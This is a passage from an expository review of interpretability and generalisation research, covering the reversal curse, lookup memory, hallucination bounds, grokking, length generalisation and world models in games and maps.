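Models readily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, because attention can match a question about B with that sentence and read off A. But training on "A is B" doesn't store "B is A", because gradient descent makes B more probable after A and the training objective doesn't require the reverse.

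Changing the training data can reduce the asymmetry. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) also improved performance by having a model draw inferences, including reversals, from facts in its prompt, then adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Both methods add the missing direction to the training text, so the model can answer reversed questions without having learned to reverse stored facts in general.

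### Adding a real lookup table to a transformer

Cheng and colleagues, who work at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, argue that transformers waste computation imitating lookup. In an example they cite, a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last word, its first few layers represent Wales as a country, the next layers represent a royal title, and only the sixth represents the person. A table could supply the whole phrase in one step.

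Their module, Engram, contains such a table. At each position, it converts the last two tokens and the last three tokens into row numbers, using fixed calculations called hashes. It then retrieves the numbers in those rows, which training has adjusted like any other parameters. There are about 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, far more than there are rows, so unrelated phrases share rows. Engram uses eight different hashes for each sequence length, so two phrases are unlikely to share all their rows.

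The model retrieves the same numbers wherever the phrase appears. To fit them to the context, it compares them with its current representation of the text and multiplies them by a gate between 0 and 1 before adding them in. If the entry doesn't suit the context, the gate should be close to zero.

The researchers compared two models with the same training data, computation per token and total size (26.7 billion parameters). Both used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The Engram model used 5.7 billion of its parameters for the lookup table instead of additional experts. The scores in the results table are percentages.

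| Test | What it mainly tests | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The lookup table improved reasoning most and the two tests of pure recall least, although one might expect it to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table relieves the early layers of recognising common phrases, which leaves more layers for other work. They found that the numbers in layer 5 of the Engram model most closely resembled those in about layer 12 of the other model. This resemblance fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the layers do the same job.

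When the researchers switched off the table in the trained model, scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to between 81 and 93 per cent. The model had never run without its table in training, so some of the loss may come from the disruption itself. Still, the difference suggests that the model stored much of its factual knowledge in the table and relied mostly on the rest of the network to answer questions about a supplied text.

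A lookup table could not replace the rest of the model. In smaller experiments, performance was best when the table received 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are idle for any given token, and declined as the table's share grew beyond that. If a transformer were already just a lookup table, giving more of its parameters to lookup should not have made it worse.

DeepSeek has since used Engram in a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes 196 billion parameters of lookup memory in 48 tables with about 16 million rows each. According to *NGM* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar memory.

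### Facts that appear once, and facts that never appear

A missing entry in a printed table leaves a visible gap, but a language model gives probabilities to possible next tokens whether or not it has stored the fact. It can therefore produce a birthday for a person it has never read about. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), show that such errors are unavoidable for a model that always guesses, and that the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data predicts how common the errors will be.

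Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which cannot be inferred from a pattern. Suppose that a source of text states people's birthdays, and that 2,000 obscure people are each as rare in it as the rare types in the earlier photograph example. In 20,000 training statements, about 736 of these people appear exactly once, as in that example, and about 736 others never appear. The next statement from the source therefore has a 3.7 per cent chance of being about an obscure person who is missing from the training data. The share of training statements whose subject appears only once is also 3.7 per cent.

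This match holds beyond the example. Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that the share of observations that occur only once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new, even when some things are far more common than others. The facts that appear once in a training set therefore give an estimate of what is missing from it, which nobody can count directly.

A model that has memorised every training statement still has no information about the people missing from its training data. If it always names a date, it gets their birthdays right about once in 365 attempts, so its overall error rate is at least about 3.7 per cent. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if a fifth of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The rate may be higher in practice, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed many exposures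 to store facts efficiently.

The bound doesn't apply to sums or spelling, where a model can use a rule to produce answers that weren't in the training data. It also doesn't apply to a model that can search for the answer or say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage models from saying "I don't know", because most give it no more credit than a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right improves the expected score. They propose that tests include a stated penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

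## Small networks trained on exact procedures

A network has to memorize birthdays, but it could either memorize sums or calculate them. To find out which it does, researchers can train a small network on part of a complete table of sums and test it on the rest.

### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock, so 90 + 10 = 3. Each number was a separate symbol without digits. The symbols themselves didn't show that 5 comes after 4, so the network had to learn everything about the numbers from the equations in which they appeared.

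Trained on half of the division table, the network answered nearly all of those equations correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it made very little progress for about 100,000 steps, then improved until it was nearly perfect after close to a million. The researchers called this late jump grokking. For most of the run, the network behaved like a lookup table with half its entries missing, and nothing in its training accuracy indicated that this would change.

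Long delays were typical only when the training set was barely large enough. With more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose together. For the composition of permutations of five objects, the network needed at least about 25 to 30 per cent of the table, and near that limit, removing another 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the network needed less than half as many examples as with most other changes to training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay outside arithmetic, with images, language and molecules, and removed it from tasks like those above.

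A rule that can be written in one line may still be hard for a network to learn. The networks failed on some tables, including the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where they memorised the training equations but did not generalise within the allotted 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

### How a network adds on a circle

Accuracy on unseen equations shows that a network has learned something general, but not what it learned. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. A lookup table of the training pairs that also used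 the rule a + b = b + a would have got only about 30 per cent of the unseen pairs right.

The counting argument can't rule out a lookup table here, because the full table needs only about 87,000 bits and the network has more than 200,000 parameters, so the researchers had to look at the weights.

They found that the network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113, so that adding 1 to a number turns its point by k/113 of a full circle. The first step converts a and b into the coordinates of their points: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and feed-forward layers then combine these to get the point for the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

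cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output layer gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this last step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113. The wrap-around needs no separate step, because 113 small turns add up to k full circles. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which is 37 modulo 113, and a point is in the same position after 150 turns as after 37.

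A single slow wave would separate the answers poorly. With k = 1, the correct answer 37 scores 1 and its neighbour 38 scores 0.998. The network instead used five faster waves and added their scores. With equal weights, the scores for 100 + 50 would be:

| Frequency k | Score for 37 | Score for 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 |
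| Total | 5 | −1.97 |

The regular waves in the weights could have been a by-product that the network didn't use, so Nanda and colleagues changed the trained network and measured its loss again. For comparison, assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 feed-forward units with formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
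| Keep only the five key frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the cosine and sine signals for the five frequencies from the feed-forward output | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the others did not raise it. The network therefore depends on these five, and most of the rest of what it computes makes its predictions slightly worse.

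This procedure contains small tables, which hold one set of coordinates for each of the 113 input numbers and another for each of the 113 answers. But each number's entry is used for all 225 pairs that include it, like the cells of Levesque's grid. The procedure is also narrow, since the network has no entry for a 114th number and cannot add modulo anything else.

### Why the jump is sudden

Nanda and colleagues tracked the mechanism through training with two measurements. For the first, they removed the five key frequencies from the output and measured the loss on the training pairs, which should barely change if the network is relying on memorized answers. For the second, they kept only the key frequencies and measured how well the network did.

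During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the waves. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the waves worsened its answers more and more, so it was increasingly relying on them even for pairs it had memorised. Meanwhile, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised part faded and the test loss suddenly dropped. The waves alone had begun to give better answers before this drop, which suggests that the memorised part had been making the network's answers to unseen pairs worse.

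Weight decay seems to drive the change. As in the regression example, one shared procedure takes smaller weights than thousands of stored answers, so shrinking the weights favours it. Varma and colleagues gave an account of this kind, summarised in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and predicted that a network which has generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on too little data, which experiments confirmed. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other way of discouraging memorisation, but Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay, so it can't be the only cause.

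The procedure may start to form even earlier than these measurements suggest. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that their accuracy was 0.40 per cent. The researchers read the timing of the waves from the weights and built idealised networks with the same timing, which reached 95.8 per cent. They conclude that grokking sharpens a procedure that is already there. I'm more cautious, because some of the accuracy comes from the clean waves they supplied.

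The frequencies a network uses depend partly on chance. In the two-layer networks of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each unit, and the random starting weights determine which one dominates.

### Multiplication and stored sub-calculations

In all of these tests, networks filled in missing entries within a table. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested problems larger than those used in training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a far larger network already trained on much of the internet, on about 1.8 million multiplications of numbers with up to four digits. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps of long multiplication gave the same pattern. The researchers also looked for grokking by training far beyond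 the point where accuracy levelled off, which cost 50,000 dollars for plain answers and 40,000 dollars for written steps, but performance on larger problems did not improve.

To explain the model's successes, Dziri and colleagues broke each problem into steps. For 7 × 49, the steps are 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. For each step in a test problem, they counted how often the same step, with everything leading up to it, appeared in the training data. These partial calculations were much more common in the training data for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. The researchers infer that the model matches stored pieces of calculation instead of following a general method. The evidence is a correlation, though, and problems made of common pieces may also be easier in other ways.

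The models' errors are better evidence for the researchers' reading. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on the first digits. Models often got these digits right when the rest of the answer was wrong, as one would expect if they had stored small procedures. Large language models seem to use similar partial methods for addition. On products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size missing from GPT-3's later training, 82.3 per cent of its correct final answers followed written steps that contained at least one mistake. The model can't have derived those answers from its steps in the ordinary way. The researchers suspect that the answers were in GPT-3's original training data, which they couldn't check.

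Dziri and colleagues also prove that independent errors at each step make long calculations fail. The same is true of a person who knows long multiplication but sometimes slips, so the proof doesn't show that a network has failed to learn the procedure. A sharp fall in accuracy just past the problem sizes a network was trained on is much harder to explain by occasional slips.

### New combinations of known parts

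In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, so there was no uncertainty about earlier training data. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and learned two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, wrapping from Z back to A, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate string before its answer.

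The models were right every time on combinations they had seen in training. When they had practised three of the four possible combinations, they got the fourth right 0.01 per cent of the time. They usually copied the nearest familiar combination. For example, a model that has never shifted the alphabet twice may correctly turn APPLE into NCCYR, but then move the first letter to the end and answer CCYRN. The correct answer is APPLE, because the second shift reverses the first. Models that had practised the two different operations in one order and were tested on the reverse order wrote the wrong intermediate string but still gave the right answer, because the order does not affect the result.

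Other changes had similar effects. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to produce four. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed on problems with more or fewer. Inserting, deleting or replacing a token in the question also lowered accuracy, especially when the change affected the letters or the names of the operations. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B showed similar trends after fine-tuning on these tasks.

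Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from training and becomes a "brittle mirage" outside them. Their theorem allows for this failure but doesn't show that it will happen, because it only sets an upper limit on the error on new data. That limit is the training error plus a term that grows with the difference between the training data and the new data, and when the two don't overlap at all, the limit is higher than the worst possible error. The evidence for their conclusion therefore comes from the experiments, in which the models had little reason to learn that operations combine freely, since only three combinations existed to learn from. The models quickly learned the missing kind of problem when it made up about 0.015 per cent of further training data, whereas a lookup table would hardly improve with so few new entries.

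Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had run into the same problem in 2018 with SCAN, a test of about 20,000 commands such as "walk twice", each paired with a sequence of actions. Their networks correctly carried out more than 99 per cent of commands that had been randomly left out of training. But when "jump" appeared in training only on its own, they correctly carried out about 1 per cent of commands such as "jump twice", although they had seen "twice" with every other verb.

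In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on a long series of short tasks, each with its own grammar and its own meanings for invented words. If the examples in one task showed that "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", the network had to answer "dax fep" with three red circles. In the next task, both words could mean something else. Memorising a word's meaning didn't help in later tasks, so the network had to learn how to combine meanings found in the examples. On a new grammar, it did about as well as human volunteers, who were right roughly 80 per cent of the time. After similar training on SCAN, it carried out more than 99 per cent of the new "jump" commands.

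So an ordinary transformer can recombine words systematically, and the earlier failures don't show a limit of the design. Lake and Baroni trained the network in exactly the skill they tested, which is a fair objection, though the training contained none of the test's answers. A more serious limitation is that the network still failed completely on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than any in training.

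### Longer inputs

Length generalisation is success on inputs longer than any in training, and it varies greatly by task. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers, and it then counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers also generalise to longer inputs when finding the most frequent item, sorting, and copying a list without repeats, but not on ordinary addition, parity, or copying a list with repeats.

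Allowing repeated items in a list changes how a transformer has to copy it. If no item repeats, the transformer can go back to the original list, find the item it just wrote, and write the next one. This method works for lists of any length. In the list A B A C, though, A is followed first by B and later by C, so the network has to keep track of its position.

Transformers have trouble with position because attention by itself ignores order. Designers add position encodings, which in the simplest scheme are a separate list of trained numbers for each position. A network trained only on inputs of up to 50 positions has no trained numbers for the 51st. It may also learn a relation between positions that holds only for sums of one length. In 52 + 37, the two tens digits are three tokens apart, but in a sum of two ten-digit numbers, matching digits are 11 tokens apart, so a network that has learned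 to look three tokens back will fail. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling matching digits with the same letter, as in a5 b2 + a3 b7. With format changes like this, transformers trained from scratch could add longer numbers than those in their training data. Writing out the steps in a suitable format also let them compute parity for longer inputs than they had trained on.

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks transfer to longer inputs. They defined a small programming language, RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They conjectured that a transformer will probably handle longer inputs if two conditions hold. A short RASP-L program must solve the task at every length, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails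 on longer inputs. Zhao and colleagues' training data did not meet the second condition, because they contained only four-letter strings and so did not rule out the program "always write four letters".

Xinting Huang, Andy Yang and colleagues proved part of this conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). Their theorem concerns an idealised learner that sees every input up to length n/2 and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all, by a measure that penalises large weights and attention between distant positions. If a single procedure of a suitable form solves the task at all lengths, then for large enough n the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length n. The procedure may use position only in limited ways, such as relations between nearby tokens and patterns that repeat at regular intervals. Many of the tasks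 that qualify can be solved by programs in C-RASP, a related language whose programs work mainly by counting.

The theorem applies to an ideal learner and doesn't give the training length needed for success. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) says no general method can compute that length, but still calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account known. Transformers can represent many tasks outside C-RASP, but longer inputs then require larger weights or a larger network, according to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025). Training tends to produce a simpler solution that works only at the lengths used in training. This may explain the finding in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that more parameters or more examples often don't help.

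*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed precision agree on every input up to a certain length, they also agree on all longer inputs. Lookup tables lack this property, since two tables can match on a billion entries and differ on the next. But the required length may be impractically large, and no real training set contains every input up to that length.

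Writing out intermediate steps helps networks solve longer problems only for some procedures. Yu Huang and colleagues compare two kinds of task in a proof about chain-of-thought training. In the first, exactly one move leads from any state to any other, as with the turns of a dial. A one-layer transformer trained on short problems of this kind also solves much longer ones. In the second, the network follows one object through a series of permutations, and many different permutations take the object from one given place to another. Training on this kind of task extends the solvable length only by a constant factor. At each step, the network has to attend to the latest result and the next move. It learns to focus sharply on these in the dial task, but in the permutation task it also attends to other parts of the text, which grow in number as the problem gets longer.

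The researchers also prove that a remedy works. The network solves problems somewhat longer than those it trained on, trains on its own written solutions, and repeats the process. Each round doubles the length of problem it can handle, up to a maximum set by the model, so ten rounds can multiply that length by 1,024. Their experiments with permutations of five objects showed the same gain. Nobody supplied answers to the longer problems, so the network couldn't have memorized them from its original training data.

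### From small networks to large ones

These experiments are possible because researchers control exactly what is in the training data. When Nanda and colleagues' network correctly added an unseen pair, they knew the pair had not been in the data. Dziri and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT-3 had seen their test problems in training, so they could only guess where its correct answers after faulty steps came from. With a small network, researchers can also remove one kind of example, train again and see what changes, which would be far too expensive with a leading language model.

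These results may not apply to large language models, which could be either worse or better at learning exact procedures. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on one small table for thousands of passes, with strong weight decay, until a single procedure had replaced the memorised answers. A large language model typically processes most of its text only a few times and has millions of things to learn at once, so it may never complete such a change for any one of them. But a network that starts from random weights and is trained on three combinations of two operations has nothing else to draw on, while a large model has been trained on an enormous variety of combinations and may already have the parts it needs.

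The methods don't transfer easily either. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one procedure in one layer, and their measurements apply only to that task. Google Research's *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?* says it isn't yet clear how to apply such techniques to today's largest models.

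## Whether networks learn the rules behind games, maps and orbits

Board games and street maps have exact rules, as modular addition does, but allow far too many possible games and routes for a network to store. A network trained only to continue lists of moves in a game is never shown the position on the board. It might still learn to track the position, because the position determines which moves are legal, or it might learn only shallow regularities, such as that players reach the corners late in the game. Researchers say that a network has a world model if it represents the hidden state, here the position on the board, and how each move changes it.

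### Probes and interventions

As a transformer processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the text. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict a fact, such as whether a square on the board is empty, from these activations. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum.

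A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With a good enough instrument, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself, so researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations until the probe decodes a different fact, run the remaining layers, and check whether the network's output changes to match.

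### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show whose disc is on a square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each square was a separate token, with no label to show which squares were its neighbours. In new games, the move the network ranked highest was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. They then removed every game that opened on square C5, a quarter of all possible games, and retrained the network. Its error rate was still only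 0.02 per cent, although a table of move sequences would have had no entries for the missing games.

Linear probes trained to classify squares as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with two layers were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Linear probes trained with these labels were right 99.6 per cent of the time.

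Li and colleagues also changed the colour of one disc in the network's activations and compared its top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the change. The intervention worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. The network therefore uses its record of the board to choose moves, even for boards that can't have appeared in training.

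The result holds for more than one network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

### A board computed by local rules

A person following a game updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT would need a layer for each update, as Nanda and colleagues point out, but it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. It has to work out the board from the whole list of moves instead.

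OthelloGPT seems to track the board partly with many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that earlier researchers found in the second layer. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this unit pushes the network towards recording B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the error. It applies only to these squares, so the network needs other units for the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

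Singh and colleagues tried to predict the activity of every unit from chains of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one of the later layers, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 units, fewer than half. They then switched off the units that responded to one pattern that makes a particular move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, but in only 0.76 per cent of cases when a different pattern made the same move legal. The units therefore help to detect particular patterns, but the network usually has other ways to find the move. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence of a more general mechanism that carries changes of ownership from one move to the next.

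The network also takes shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often identified all the legal moves before the layer where its record of the board became fully correct. When few empty squares remain, most of them may be legal, so a cruder rule can be enough. But changing the recorded board late in the game still changed the network's moves, which suggests that it uses both the board record and a cruder rule.

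### Chess without search

Most strong chess programs examine many possible continuations before they move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without doing this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move separately and picks the best. Unlike Othello-GPT, it is given the board, so the experiment tests its ability to judge positions but not to track them.

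The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions were in its training data. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. In ordinary games, 14.7 per cent of test positions had appeared in training, mostly from the opening, but nearly every game soon reached new positions. The network was also too small to store its training examples. Each estimate fell into one of 128 ranges and takes up to 7 bits to record, so recording them all would take up to about 107 billion bits. The network's parameters, at 16 bits each, hold about 4 billion bits.

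Its rating against other programs was only 2299, while Stockfish, with the time limit used to make the training data, was rated 2713. Under the rating formula, a player that far behind is expected to score about 8 per cent against the stronger one. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more than people do, that people often resign lost games that programs would play on, and that the ratings against people and programs may not be comparable.

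The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all looked certain to win, it might switch between plans without completing any of them. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five had an estimated winning chance above 99 per cent, so the ratings partly reflect Stockfish's help. The network also received no earlier positions as input, so it couldn't detect when a move would allow a draw by repeating a position for the third time.

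The network could judge new positions by combining thousands of patterns or by looking ahead within its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, examines a different network, from the program Leela Chess Zero. They found that this network represents good future moves and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on those representations. This is evidence that a network can learn some look-ahead, but not that it uses look-ahead in every position.

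### Circular groups in Go

Programs that far outplay any person at the board game Go can still lose to a simple trick. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general.

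The opponent lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't react to the danger until it is too late to save its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the same trick to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

The capture rule is the same for a ring as for any other shape, so KataGo's estimate of whether a group is safe must depend on something that usually matches the rule but fails for rings. KataGo also searches ahead, but its network guides the search, so the search can miss the danger when the network is confidently wrong.

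In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs. They trained Go programs on circular positions, trained them against a series of new attackers, and replaced the usual network with a transformer. Some of the repairs stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the circular attack. Training on examples of one failure therefore didn't teach the programs a rule that covered all circular groups.

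### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A program can make legal moves with little information about the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

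"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (2024) introduced stricter tests and applied them to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-east". One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks.

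If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The compression score measures how consistently a network applies this rule. Some continuations are legal from one state but not from another, and the distinction score measures how many of these the network correctly identifies. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. All figures are percentages.

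| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 10 | 20 | 99 | 6 | 0 |
| Altered shortest | 100 | 5 | 24 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 51 |

The first network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time for pairs of places it hadn't seen together, but even occasional detours ruined its directions. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the rate the network made them, was much closer to the real one, so a few random errors couldn't explain the flaws in the network's map.

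Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion about the random-walk network by examining its activations. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from them with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. In 200 test cases, they replaced the network's record of the current intersection with its record of one next to the destination. The network then chose the correct turn from the new intersection 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted a random intersection.

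According to Beckmann and colleagues, this network has a good map but sometimes loses track of the current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of numbers. On unusually long routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the network may confuse it with another. The routes used to draw the map typically took 32 moves from start to destination, while training routes began about 9 moves from their destination. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In their version of the test with 75 per cent detours, success rose from 63.1 to only 71.9 per cent, so the weakened signal may not explain all the failures.

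This defence doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections with the same accuracy. A network trained only on efficient routes can do well in training without learning the streets those routes seldom use, while random walks cover many more combinations. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello. The network trained on random games passed their tests, but one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as they introduced detours. In both cases the random datasets were also much larger, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

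### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, which follows Newton's law:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had already based its predictions on this law, it should have easily learned to give the right forces, but the forces it gave were inaccurate. The researchers used a program to find a formula that fitted those forces. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas.

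The experiment shows that accurate predictions aren't enough to conclude that a network has found the law behind its data, or that it will do well on a related task that depends on the same law. The network may still have had a general method for predicting orbits. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them with a force, so accurate prediction doesn't require the law of gravitation.

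### The 15 puzzle

In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid with one empty space to put them in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small transformer on a million solutions. Each consisted of a random starting arrangement written as 16 tokens, the moves a standard solving program made from there, and a token to mark the end.

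On 3,000 new random arrangements, the network reproduced the program's exact moves 2,996 times. Of the other four, it solved two by a different route and failed on two. There are more than 10 trillion solvable arrangements, so it could have seen only about one in 10 million of them as starting positions. But when Bhatia gave it a puzzle one move from completion, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved and it only had to write the end token. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

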